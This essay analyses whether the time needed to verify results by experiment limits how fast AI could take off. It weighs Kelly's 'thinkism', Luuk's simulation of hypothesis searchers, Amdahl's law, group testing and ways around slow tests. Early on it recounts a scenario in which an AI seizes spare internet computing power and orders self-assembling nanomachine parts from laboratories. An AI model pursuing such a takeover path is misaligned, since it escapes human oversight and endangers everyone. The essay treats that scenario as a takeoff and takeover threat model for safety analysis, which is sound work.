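# Does the time needed to test scientific results limit how fast AI can take off?

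## The claim that knowledge grows only as fast as it can be tested

AI takeoff is the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an improved successor, which could do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion". People who think something like it could happen still disagree about how long it would take. This matters because governments and companies would have time to adapt if takeoff lasted several years, but not if it lasted several days.

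One argument for the slow answer starts from the way science works. Somebody proposes a hypothesis, a drug design or a proof, and at that point it is only a candidate result. It becomes more than that through verification, a check by a method that could have shown it to be false: an experiment, an observation, a trial, a proof check, a replication. Many of these checks happen in cell cultures and hospital wards, where a faster thinker has no obvious advantage. Written out, the argument runs:

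1. Progress in knowledge is progress in verified knowledge.
2. Verification takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove.
3. A fast takeoff needs a great deal of new knowledge.
4. So takeoff cannot be fast.

Hardly anyone denies that some tests are slow. Whether slow tests limit how fast AI can take off depends first on what "fast" means, and writers have used the word for very different lengths of time.

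### How fast is a fast takeoff?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had put it at "weeks or less" in 2008. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes both and counts a takeoff of up to a couple of weeks as fast and one of months to years as slow. Later writers have also used "fast" for takeoffs of several months or about a year. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, would call even a century-long rise to a thousand times the human level an explosion of sorts, though he thinks it matters a lot to the public whether the first human-level system doubles its intelligence in two months or in five years.

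So a takeoff of eight months is slow for Luuk and fast for some of the people he might want to argue with. The difference matters because a necessary step that takes a week, such as growing a cell culture, would rule out a takeoff in an afternoon but hardly matter to a takeoff of a year, which has time for fifty such cultures in a row.

### "Thinkism" and the reply to it

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, named the opposing view in *Thinkism*, a blog essay from late 2008. By "thinkism" he meant the belief that anyone who thinks cleverly enough about a problem can solve it. He was criticizing a scenario then in circulation, in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, e-mails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a self-assembling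 nanomachine by courier.

Kelly diagnoses "a confusion between intelligence and work". Intelligence supplies the ideas. Work means building the apparatus, running it, watching prototypes fail, and it supplies the data that separate the right idea from the wrong ones. Nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading everything ever published about cells, because the necessary data are not in there yet. Nobody could contemplate the record of past nuclear experiments and come up with a working fusion reactor in a day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation doesn't get around this, in his view, since somebody has to check the simulated cell against a real one, and the real one lives at its own speed. (A reader of his later repost objected that once enough of the world sits in a digital model, experimenting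 on the model simply is thinking. That seems right for the parts of the model that somebody has already checked.)

Kelly expects smarter-than-human AI to be possible, quite likely before 2045, and hopes it will speed up discovery significantly, but he rules out instant discovery in "the minute, hour, day or year" after it appears. Ruling out a whole year is bold, because he also says experiments on living things take years, months, "or at least days", and a wait of days does not by itself add up to a year. To support the claim, he would need to know how many experiments have to follow one another, which the essay doesn't estimate.

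Kelly's examples, a cure for ageing and a fusion reactor, also don't quite fit an argument about takeoff. An AI might produce them after it had far surpassed us, but it is much less clear that it would need either to reach that point. Loosemore guesses that the quickest route to more intelligence is faster hardware, which would take some laboratory work but no biology. Luuk grants that a system might already have the knowledge it needs, or might get it by trial and error on computers. Premise 3 is about how much new knowledge takeoff requires and what kind, while Kelly's essay mostly shows that transforming the world would require a lot.

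The most detailed answer to Kelly is a long blog post, *Think Twice* (2013). *Think Twice* splits the dispute into two questions: how much evidence a reasoner needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster.

In discussing the evidence a reasoner needs, the post lists cases in which people had everything required for an invention or discovery but failed to make it. The ancient world had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody discovered cells with them until 1665. These cases suggest that a shortage of ideas, rather than of data, has sometimes held people back for centuries. But they rely on hindsight. We know that the balloon flew, while a Roman would have seen it as one of countless things to try and would have had to test them to learn which worked.

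*Think Twice* adds an experiment on perception in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information. The participants had presumably seen pictures of Napoleon before, and a reasoner who already knows a great deal needs very little new evidence. This is encouraging for an AI that has read the whole scientific literature, but less so for questions the literature doesn't cover.

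The post cites the Second World War as evidence that experiments can go faster. Radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years. By an estimate the post calls subjective, innovation was perhaps three or four times faster than in the years before. More money and more motivated scientists were enough to achieve this, even though natural processes ran no faster. Even so, a fourfold speedup would only shorten twelve years of work to three years, which is still far longer than a week.

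The post also imagines minds running ten million times faster than ours. To such a mind, a week's wait for a cell culture would feel like about 190,000 years. Almost all the time spent on research would then be waiting for experiments. *Think Twice* accepts that physical experiments would still have to confirm an AI's models, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They disagree about how many experiments are needed and how long each one takes.

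### Does progress require testing?

Premise 1 sounds like a truism. Among philosophers of science it is one position of several.

Bird (2007) holds in *What is Scientific Progress?* that progress is "precisely the accumulation of scientific knowledge". In the philosophers' sense, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they have adequate grounds for believing it, which philosophers call justification. Bird's main example is René Blondlot, a French physicist who thought he had observed a new kind of radiation, N-rays, but was relying on observations he had reason to distrust. N-rays don't exist, but Bird argues that even if they did, Blondlot would have been right only by luck, and his belief would not have counted as scientific progress.

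Even this falls a little short of premise 1, because justification can come from calculation and argument as well as from experiments. A good enough thinker could therefore add to knowledge using data that others had already collected. Luuk closes this gap by counting a proposition as knowledge if and only if it has passed an agreed test, which makes premise 1 true only by definition.

Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, a survey of the debate, sets three rivals beside Bird's account. The first, which Karl Popper proposed and Ilkka Niiniluoto developed, measures progress by closeness to the truth. A function Tr(T, C) gives each theory T a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches C, the complete truth about the world, and science progresses when a theory with a higher score replaces one with a lower. Evidence appears nowhere in that formula. It comes in through a separate quantity, expected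 truthlikeness:

ExTr(T, E) = Σ Pr(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(T, Cᵢ)

Here each Cᵢ is one way the world might be. The formula averages the theory's score over all of these possibilities, weighting each by its probability given the evidence E. A test changes these probabilities, and so changes our reasons for thinking that we have made progress, but any actual progress happened when we adopted the better theory.

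Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan measured progress by problems solved, as judged by the scientists in a given tradition. Some of these problems are contradictions between theories, which scientists may be able to resolve without an experiment. But the problems needn't be real. Nicole d'Oresme, a medieval scholar, believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and on Laudan's view a theory explaining how it did so would have counted as progress for people who shared that belief. This account is a poor guide to takeoff, because an AI that solved only imaginary problems would gain no new ability to affect the world.

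Dellsén himself measures progress by understanding, which increases when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world. In 1905 Einstein used the kinetic theory of heat to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. That theory was highly speculative at the time, but Dellsén still counts the explanation as progress.

On three of the four accounts, progress can outpace testing. This weakens premise 1 less than it might seem to. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress Without Justification*, distinguishes what constitutes progress from what promotes it. He thinks it is hard to exaggerate how much testing promotes progress, which without tests would be "a matter of pure guesswork". Rowbottom (2008), in *N-rays and the semantic view of scientific progress*, likewise suggested that justification may be only a means to progress. If so, the premise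 should say that *reliable* progress needs testing. How much testing it needs then depends on how good the guesses are, and an AI might guess better than we do.

Better reasoning lets a researcher build further on untested results, but small errors limit how far. Dellsén considers two independent claims, each 94% likely to be true. Each clears a 90% threshold for justification, but the chance that both are true is only about 88%, which falls short. He uses this to argue that unifying several laws into one can be progress even when the unified law is not yet justified. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that builds ten untested results on top of one another. If each is 94% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are true is about 54%. To keep that chance at 90%, the AI would need to be about 99% sure of each result, and its confidence would have to be accurate.

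Scientific progress can take even longer if it is defined as growth in understanding rather than knowledge. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) adopt Dellsén's account and insist that the understanding be human. They count an AI's result as only potential progress if nobody can explain it, even if it has passed every check.

### Acting on a belief before anyone has tested it

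The claim that knowledge grows only as fast as it can be tested is weaker for takeoff than for science, because takeoff concerns what an AI can do. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and that they still use lithium that way. Doctors at least had evidence that these treatments worked, but a belief can be useful even without such evidence. If a Roman had guessed that a large bag of hot air would lift a basket, and had built one, it would have flown whether or not he had any evidence beforehand. The first flight would have tested his guess and given him the benefit of it at the same time.

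Someone who acts on a guess without testing it first risks failed attempts, and a failed attempt can take as long as a failed experiment. If each independent attempt works with probability *p*, success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. That is barely more than one attempt at 90%, so acting straight away makes sense, but it is a hundred at 1%, which amounts to trial and error. Failures that are hard or impossible to undo, such as poisoning a patient, are a reason to test first even when the odds are good.

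Luuk considers the objection that a superintelligence could get what it needs by reasoning alone. He replies that discoveries made by reasoning became knowledge only once experiments had confirmed them. This follows from his definition of knowledge, but it gives no one a reason to wait for confirmation before acting. His fallback argument is better. If reasoning were enough, the obstacle would shift from finding things out to having the access and tools to act on them.

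### Three meanings of "cannot be sped up"

Premise 2 combines three claims. Test latency is the time from starting a test to having its answer, and test throughput is the number of tests completed in a given time. *Think Twice* describes a screening robot that runs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, each on 23 billionths of a litre of a compound. Running them together multiplies throughput by 1,536 but doesn't shorten the chemist's wait for the first result. If each of a project's *n* tests depends on the one before and has a latency of *L*, the tests take at least *n* × *L*. If people then take a time *A* to accept the outcome, the project lasts at least *n* × *L* + *A*. Someone who says that verification cannot go faster may be referring to any of the three quantities.

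**Each test has a minimum latency.** Kelly makes this point about the metabolism of the cell. *Think Twice* suggests using artificial chemical networks to imitate a cell at higher speed, and much smaller apparatus, such as a grain of diamond falling through a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of weights dropped from the tower of Pisa. Loosemore admits that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, just as nine women cannot make a baby in a month, but he thinks the limits are far off. He argues that laboratories complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is slow, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they had run out of talent and faster methods at the same time. The complaints are anecdotal, as he acknowledges, and at most they imply that some tests can go faster. Evidence of how much faster has to come from particular fields: particle physics and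 drug trials, where long waits look hardest to avoid; DNA sequencing, where waits have changed enormously; and AI research, where the experiment is itself a computation.

Kelly implicitly assumes that the number of tests cannot fall when he writes that immortality would take many generations of experiments. *Think Twice* replies that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If each experiment takes a week and they run in sequence, that would cut the total from about nineteen years to ten weeks. The post presents this only as a possibility, though, and gives no example of anyone achieving such a saving. Tests can also run in parallel, and if none of the thousand depended on another, they could all be done in a week. Luuk objects that discoveries build on earlier discoveries, so some tests must still run in sequence. Protein structure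 prediction is the most promising place to look for tests that became unnecessary, and automated laboratories are a good place to see how much parallel testing helps.

**People must accept the result.** In 1815–1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed a theory of light as a wave, against Newton's theory of light as particles. It correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. According to Dellsén, some French physicists were convinced by the early 1820s, but many British ones stayed with Newton's theory, and it took until the 1830s for the holdouts to dwindle to a few. For most of that time the theory lacked only agreement, which a faster experiment or a cleverer Fresnel would not obviously have produced. Peer review, mathematics and the approval of new medicines all bear on how long such delays last. Whether they matter for takeoff depends on who has to be convinced. An AI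 that uses its results only in its own work doesn't need to convince anyone else, but a company still has to wait for a regulator's approval before selling a new drug.

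## How a fixed waiting time caps the overall speed-up

Even where nobody has to approve a result, waiting matters more as thinking gets faster. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking, writing and planning, and one year of waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that works a thousand times faster does the nine years of work in a little over three days. The experiments still take a year, so the project takes a year and three days. That is about 9.9 times faster than before, and an infinitely fast AI would save only three more days.

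Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Call the time that faster thinking can shorten *C*, the fixed time *F*, and the speed-up of the thinking *s*. Then

new total time = *C* / *s* + *F*

The overall speed-up is the old total, *C* + *F*, divided by the new one. If *f* is the fixed share of the original time, this comes to

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) / *s* + *f*)

As *s* grows, the first term in the bracket vanishes and the overall speed-up approaches 1/*f*.

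| Fixed share of the project | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If fixed waiting takes up 10% of a project's original time, making the thinking a thousand times faster instead of ten times faster won't double the overall speed-up, but if waiting takes up 0.1%, the same change multiplies the overall speed-up by about fifty.

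Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that linking many processors together was the way forward for computers. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in practice were for what he called data management housekeeping, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. He thought a dedicated system might halve that share but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so the housekeeping alone would limit any such machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. People who cite Amdahl's law rarely repeat his remark that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, though it was always hard to foresee how, because bottlenecks that were easy to overcome would not have remained.

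*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to chip design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time, an AI that writes twenty times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. However fast the AI writes, the whole job can't get more than 1.25 times faster. The 20% is only an illustration, and an AI that also sped up debugging and checking would have a higher ceiling.

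Amdahl's law limits how many times faster research can get, which doesn't by itself limit how fast AI can take off. Under a tenfold cap, research that used to take ten years still takes at least one year, and research that used to take ten weeks takes at least one week. Only the one-year minimum would be a problem for someone who expects a takeoff within months. An argument from the law to a slow takeoff therefore needs the length of the fixed time in weeks or years, not just its share of the total.

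The formula also assumes that thinking and waiting happen one after the other, but scientists often think while an experiment runs. If a team plans next month's experiment during this month's, its planning adds nothing to the total time, so planning a thousand times faster saves nothing. For projects like that, the formula overstates the speed-up from faster thinking.

But this cap is too strict if the waiting time can be shortened. In the ten-year project, waiting takes up a tenth of the time at first, and more than 99% of it once the thinking is a thousand times faster. Cutting the wait from a year to six months would have shortened the original project by only 5%, but it would nearly double the speed of the accelerated one. A fast-thinking AI would therefore have good reason to work on speeding up the tests, and most of the disagreement is about how much it could speed them up.

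### Why more laboratories do not shorten a chain

Running more tests at once only helps with tests that don't depend on each other, and in many projects some do. If a project needs ten rounds of ten tests, each test takes a week, and each round depends on the results of the one before, the work takes ten weeks whether there are ten laboratory benches or a thousand.

In general, *n* tests of latency *L*, on *W* benches, with a longest chain of *d* tests, take at least

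*L* × the larger of *n*/*W* and *d*

Adding more benches shrinks *n*/*W* but does not change *d*. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same kind of limit for people who work with AI agents. The fixed part is the novel share of a task, which a person has to think through no matter how many agents are available. As a counterpoint, the paper cites Gustafson's law, which implies that people with more agents can take on more routine problems in the same time, even if no single problem gets solved sooner. Similarly, a thousand new laboratories could study a thousand diseases at once without curing any one of them earlier. Parallel testing would therefore help takeoff a great deal if AI advanced through many small, independent improvements, but very little if it advanced through one long series of discoveries.

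If the only reason to wait for a result is to learn which test to run next, a laboratory could run every test it might need at once. A chain of ten yes/no tests has 1,023 possible tests, counting both branches at every step. If each test takes a week, a laboratory with 1,023 benches would have all the answers after one week instead of ten. This fails when a test needs something the previous test physically produced, such as a cell line. The number of benches also roughly doubles with every added step, so a chain of twenty would need over a million.

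### A model of an intelligent searcher

Luuk, who counts only claims that have passed experimental tests as knowledge, has built these ideas into a model. He calls one system more intelligent than another if, with the same knowledge and computing budget, the hypotheses it proposes pass their tests more often, with extra weight for those it ranks highest. Intelligence in this sense affects which hypothesis gets tested but has no effect on the test itself.

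At each step, an agent in the model faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are productive, meaning that confirming one would increase the agent's abilities. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise it picks at random, and then it succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of a productive choice is therefore

β + (1 − β) × *r*

Suppose a very intelligent agent with β = 0.9 and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 choose from a pool in which one hypothesis in ten is productive. The first chooses well with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the second with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the intelligent agent finds productive hypotheses about 4.8 times as fast. If half the pool is productive, its advantage falls to 1.7, because random picks work half the time. If one in a hundred is productive, the advantage is 8.3. As productive hypotheses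 become very rare, the advantage approaches but never exceeds 0.9/0.1 = 9. Luuk concludes that the advantage of intelligence cannot exceed the ratio of the two βs, however difficult the task.

He tested this with a simulation. Each agent tries to raise a score that depends on a hundred real hypotheses, which work like switches. Flipping one can help or hurt, depending on how between two and six others are set. The pool may also contain duds that never do anything, up to nine for each real hypothesis. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, as in the technology tree of a strategy game. A test takes 1 unit of time in fast domains and 100 in slow ones. In two of the six scenarios, ten hypotheses on which many others depend also require authorisation, which multiplies the time for those tests by 20 in the fast domain and by 5 in the slow one. Luuk ran each scenario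 100 times at each of five levels of β and measured how long the agent took to make all the gains available to it. The mean times for three of the levels were:

| Scenario | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 (perfect chooser) | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already present, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already present, 3 duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
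| Little knowledge, fast tests, 9 duds per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| The same with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Little knowledge, slow tests, 9 duds per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| The same with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

All the advantages stay below the predicted ceiling of 9. The perfect chooser, which never wastes a test if a productive one is available, still needs 902 units in the slow domain and 9.4 in the fast one. Luuk interprets the 902 units as a minimum that no amount of intelligence can lower.

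Within the model, the floor is real, and it comes from the length of each test. The perfect chooser runs nearly the same number of tests in both domains, about nine, since 902 divided by 100 units per test and 9.4 divided by 1 both give about nine. It takes about a hundred times longer in one domain because Luuk made the tests there a hundred times longer. The simulation's time units don't correspond to any real length of time. If a slow test takes a day, the perfect chooser finishes in about nine days. If it takes a week, the perfect chooser finishes in about nine weeks, which many people would call a fast takeoff, and if it takes a year, in about nine years.

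Agents confirmed 9 to 12 hypotheses on average because of how the artificial landscape is built, and a bigger landscape would have required more, so the nine is not an estimate of any real quantity. Neither Kelly's essay nor this simulation provides an estimate of how many discoveries a takeoff needs or how many of them must follow one another.

### The dilemma for fast takeoff

The first two scenarios differ only in the number of duds. With three duds added per real hypothesis, the ordinary agent takes 98 tests instead of 22, while the intelligent agent takes 13 instead of 12. The intelligent agent's advantage rises from 1.8 times to 7.5 times almost entirely because the ordinary agent got slower.

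Luuk argues that a superintelligence adds little if most hypotheses are productive, because almost any searcher would then make progress. If most are unproductive, a superintelligence has a large advantage, but someone still has to test the hypotheses to find the good ones, and tests in the physical world take a long time. People who believe in fast takeoff usually assume both that intelligence gives a large advantage and that the whole process is short, but Luuk points out that the first doesn't imply the second.

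A large advantage over a less intelligent agent does not by itself make a takeoff fast, and people do confuse the two. A fast takeoff only requires the process to be short. The intelligent agent finishes in 12 or 13 tests in both scenarios, and whether this is fast depends on how long a test takes, not on how badly another agent would have done. The second half of the dilemma therefore relies on physical tests being slow, which is premise 2 of the original argument. Where tests are quick, an agent can have a large advantage and also finish quickly. As Luuk acknowledges, the intelligent agent in the fast domain without delays has an 8.6-fold advantage and needs only 10.5 units of time.

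He also fairly points out that a perfect chooser, which always picks the right hypothesis before testing it, would already have to know the answer and so wouldn't need experiments. Any real agent has incomplete knowledge, so its β is below 1. This makes 902 units optimistic for a searcher that tests one hypothesis at a time, but it doesn't show what happens when a searcher tests in some other way.

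### How much depends on the assumptions

**The ceiling depends on the chosen βs.** Nobody has measured the β of an ordinary scientist. If it were 0.009 instead of 0.1, the ceiling against an agent with β = 0.9 would be 100, and in the simulation that pair reached an advantage of 55. Against a completely random searcher (β = 0), the formula has no ceiling, and the advantage grows without limit as productive hypotheses become rarer. Since no agent's β can exceed 1, the largest possible ceiling is 1 divided by the weaker agent's β.

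In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of laboratories in which software picks the next experiment and robots carry it out. To do as well as the software, a simpler method of choosing experiments needed a median of 6 times as many, with a range of 1.3 to 100 times. The highest figure came from a simulated search for ways to make thin metal films, where 100 experiments chosen by the software matched 10,000 random ones. The savings tended to be larger when there were more quantities to adjust.

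Most of these numbers compare software with random sampling, and chemists don't work at random, so they are less comparable to Luuk's 9 than they look. The few comparisons with people show smaller gains. In one, on finding the best temperature for a synthesis, experts took 13 or 14 trials and the software took ten. In another, fifty expert chemists got yields 15% higher than the software over the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within fifty experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This was statistical software, not a superintelligence, so the figures are better evidence of what is already possible than of any limit.

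The software needed fewer experiments because each result gave it information about similar experiments it hadn't run. If a film heated to 200 degrees comes out badly, one heated to 205 probably will too. In Luuk's simulation, a failed test eliminates a single hypothesis and β stays the same, so an agent never learns from its failures how to choose better.

**One test can check many hypotheses.** Suppose exactly one of a thousand compounds works, and a test can reliably show whether a mixture contains it. Testing the compounds one by one in random order takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half of them shows which half contains the working compound. Repeating this on the remaining candidates halves their number each time, so ten tests are enough to find it.

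It takes at least ten yes/no tests to guarantee finding the right compound among a thousand. Nine tests have only 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers, while ten have 1,024. Tests with more possible outcomes would reduce the number needed. If each test could sort the compounds into ten groups, three would be enough.

Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace this way of splitting candidates to Robert Dorfman, who in 1943 suggested screening soldiers for syphilis by mixing their blood samples. His method tests each pool of samples, then individually tests everyone in the positive pools. Finding one infected person among a thousand this way takes about 63 tests at most. Halving takes only ten, but they must run one after another, while Dorfman's method needs only two rounds. Laboratories used his method more than any other pooling method during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly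 because PCR tests were slow and two rounds were quicker than many.

If only one compound works, the chemist can find it with ten tests run at the same time, which means waiting once instead of 500 times. The chemist numbers the compounds from 0 to 999 and writes each number in binary, using ten digits. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. A positive test means that the working compound has a 1 in that position, and a negative test means it has a 0, so the ten results together give its number.

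The searcher that halves the pool has no idea which compound is right, so its β is 0. Yet it needs about ten tests, roughly the same average as Luuk's ordinary agent, which picks the right compound a tenth of the time. A better way of testing makes up for not knowing which compound to test. Luuk replies that more informative experiments would save only a constant factor, and that his perfect chooser already needs close to the minimum number of tests. The perfect chooser does, but only because it somehow knows the answer in advance. For everyone else, the factor grows with the number of candidates. It is 50 for a thousand candidates and 25,000 for a million, since halving a million takes twenty tests and checking them one by one takes half a million.

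Splitting works only if candidates can be tested together and few of them are successes. 500 drugs in one dish may react with each other or be too dilute to detect, and nobody can build 500 fusion reactors to find out whether one of them works. Aldridge and colleagues report that once about 37% of the items are positive, no scheme that must be certain of its answer can improve on testing every item separately. Luuk's intelligent agent also has its large advantage when successes are rare, so splitting could save the most testing in the searches that most need intelligence.

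Splitting doesn't remove the minimum testing time. An agent that must make nine discoveries in a row still needs at least nine rounds of testing, unless it can test several of them together. For example, it could build a machine that relies on all nine untested ideas, and if the machine works, that one test replaces nine. But small doubts about each idea add up, so this is a good bet only if the agent is almost certain of every one. If the machine fails, the agent has to find out which part was wrong.

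The simulation runs tests one at a time, even when they don't depend on each other. Its largest pool has a thousand hypotheses, a hundred true and nine hundred false. With a thousand benches, even a random searcher could test every available hypothesis at once. It would then wait mainly where one hypothesis had to be confirmed before another could be tested, and its β would hardly matter. The 902 units would also shrink for any agent whose nine tests did not all depend on each other. Luuk answers that parallel tests raise throughput without reducing latency, and that running them on a large scale takes money and permission. The first point supports the floor only when each test depends on the result of the one before it.

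Luuk's model assumes that the duration of a test never changes, which he calls its strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent a quicker test, but he argues that it would then have to validate the new method with tests at the old speed. He is right that this takes time, but he grants that later tests could then become much faster, and his simulation leaves this out. Leaving it out can make the total time look much longer than it would be. Suppose a chain of thirty tests takes 100 units of time per test, or 3,000 in all. If an agent first spends 500 units developing and checking a method that takes 10 units per test, the total falls to 800. For a chain of nine tests, the total falls only from 900 to 590. New methods therefore save the most time in long chains, where a fixed test duration would cause the longest delays.

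The minimum total time would hardly grow with the number of tests if each test also led to an improvement that halved the length of the next. Starting from 100 units, the total would be 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, which never reaches 200. Nothing suggests that laboratories could keep halving test times for long, and the time a cell takes to divide certainly sets some limit. But that limit depends on cells and instruments, and it can't be found with a model that fixes the length of each test in advance.

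### Six ways around a slow test

The fullest list of ways around this limit is in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page accepts Amdahl's law and illustrates it with a three-hour grocery trip, two hours of which are spent travelling on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which is only two and a half times faster, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The page then argues that science is less constrained than this, since thinking can partly replace experiments. It lists six ways to do so, each of which contradicts an assumption of Luuk's model.

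| Way around a slow test | Assumption of the model that it denies |
|---|---|
| Find the answer in observations that already exist | A hypothesis needs a new test before anyone can use it |
| Think of a test that is just as reliable but faster | Every test has a fixed duration |
| Run many quick but less reliable tests side by side | Tests have a fixed duration and run one at a time |
| Run many tests in one experiment and untangle the data afterwards | Each test checks one hypothesis |
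| Build devices that carry out experiments faster | Intelligence does not affect the duration of a test |
| Build something that works whichever of the ten best guesses is right | The agent must settle one question before building on the answer |

The page gives few numbers, so it is unclear how much time each of these would save. Many poor tests could replace one good one. If a quick test is right 80% of the time, the majority of nine such tests is right 98% of the time, provided they err independently. But nine experiments on mice may all give the same wrong answer because mice differ from people. More thinking can help design quick tests that fail for different reasons, but someone then has to check that they do.

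The supplement gives two examples of answers that already lie in existing data. AIs learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation, and careful thinkers could supposedly have accepted Einstein's theory of gravity years before the famous eclipse observations. The robots benefit from mechanics that people tested long ago, so relying on existing data is most promising where scientists have already done the relevant experiments.

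Preparing for every possibility quickly gets harder as the number of open questions grows. A device that works under any of ten answers to one question may be feasible, but with three such questions it would have to work under a thousand combinations. This method can therefore replace a few tests at the end of a project more easily than it can replace a long series of them.

The examples of faster devices are the most speculative. Two in the supplement are only questions about whether a laboratory could supply a single bacterium that makes every drug the AI selects for testing, or one that takes instructions by radio. The supplement's real example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after changing its methods and equipment.

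The supplement compares software with space probes as evidence that people already adapt to expensive tests. Programmers can try a change in minutes, so they release unfinished programs and fix what breaks. Engineers can't do that with a probe on its way to Jupiter, so they check everything beforehand, fit in as many experiments as they can, and include general-purpose instruments for trying new ideas later without another launch. The comparison shows that people get by with fewer tests when each one is expensive, but it is weaker evidence on speed, because probes take years to build, and much of that time goes on the careful preparation that makes repeated launches unnecessary. A mind thinking 10,000 times faster would finish the planning sooner but would still have to build the probe and wait for it to arrive.

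The supplement acknowledges that the need for data may limit how quickly an AI can act, and claims only that this limit is probably much weaker than it seems. The six ways it describes reduce the number of sequential tests, *n*, or the latency of each, *L*, but not *A*, the time people take to accept a result. Acceptance time could matter even where tests are quick. When Luuk added authorisation delays to the fast domain, the ordinary agent took 1.6 times as long, while the intelligent agent took almost five times as long because it had little other waiting left.

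## General relativity and the Higgs boson: theories that waited for evidence

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as its example of an answer that could be found in existing data. The page claims that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. It also claims that this wait blocked no real progress, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The wait for the Higgs boson was much longer, from its prediction in 1964 to its detection in 2012.

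### The eight-year wait was really four years

General relativity explains gravity as a curvature of space and time. In 1911, before he had the complete theory, Einstein used the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent to calculate that a ray of starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He published the complete theory on 25 November 1915. *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) explains that this theory predicts 1.75 arcseconds, twice the bending expected if gravity bends light but space is not curved. Astronomers tested the prediction during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919 and announced the result on 6 November. The result supported the complete theory, which had waited just under four years, and showed that the 1911 prediction was wrong.

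Astronomers tried to test the 1911 prediction. *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (Crispino and Paolantonio, 2020) describes how Charles Perrine took an expedition to Brazil for the eclipse of October 1912, but rain prevented observations. In August 1914 three teams set out for the Russian Empire. The outbreak of war stopped the German team, and clouds prevented the other two from making measurements. If any of these attempts had worked, the result would have counted against Einstein, though how strongly would have depended on the telescope. The best instrument of 1919 had an error of 0.18 arcseconds, and the gap between the 1911 prediction of 0.83 and the true value is about five times that. Another telescope that year had an error of 0.45, which would have left the result open to dispute.

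By 1914 physicists had two serious candidates for a relativistic theory of gravity. Einstein's draft theory of 1913 kept the figure of 0.83, and a rival theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström predicted no bending at all. A good measurement would have ruled out both and left nothing in their place. It might have sent Einstein back to his equations sooner, or it might have given everyone else a reason to ignore him. With a clear sky, observations in 1912 or 1914 could have shown that Einstein's prediction was wrong, which he only worked out in late 1915. The wait for evidence therefore delayed the discovery of this error, and the supplement's account leaves out that delay.

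### What Mercury had already shown

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 arcseconds of turning per century, but astronomers in Einstein's day measured about 45 more, give or take 5, that Newton's theory could not explain. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had identified the discrepancy in 1859. On 18 November 1915, Einstein showed that his new theory predicts an extra 43 arcseconds per century. In Luuk's model, every hypothesis requires a new test, but Einstein tested this one with a calculation that he could compare with existing measurements.

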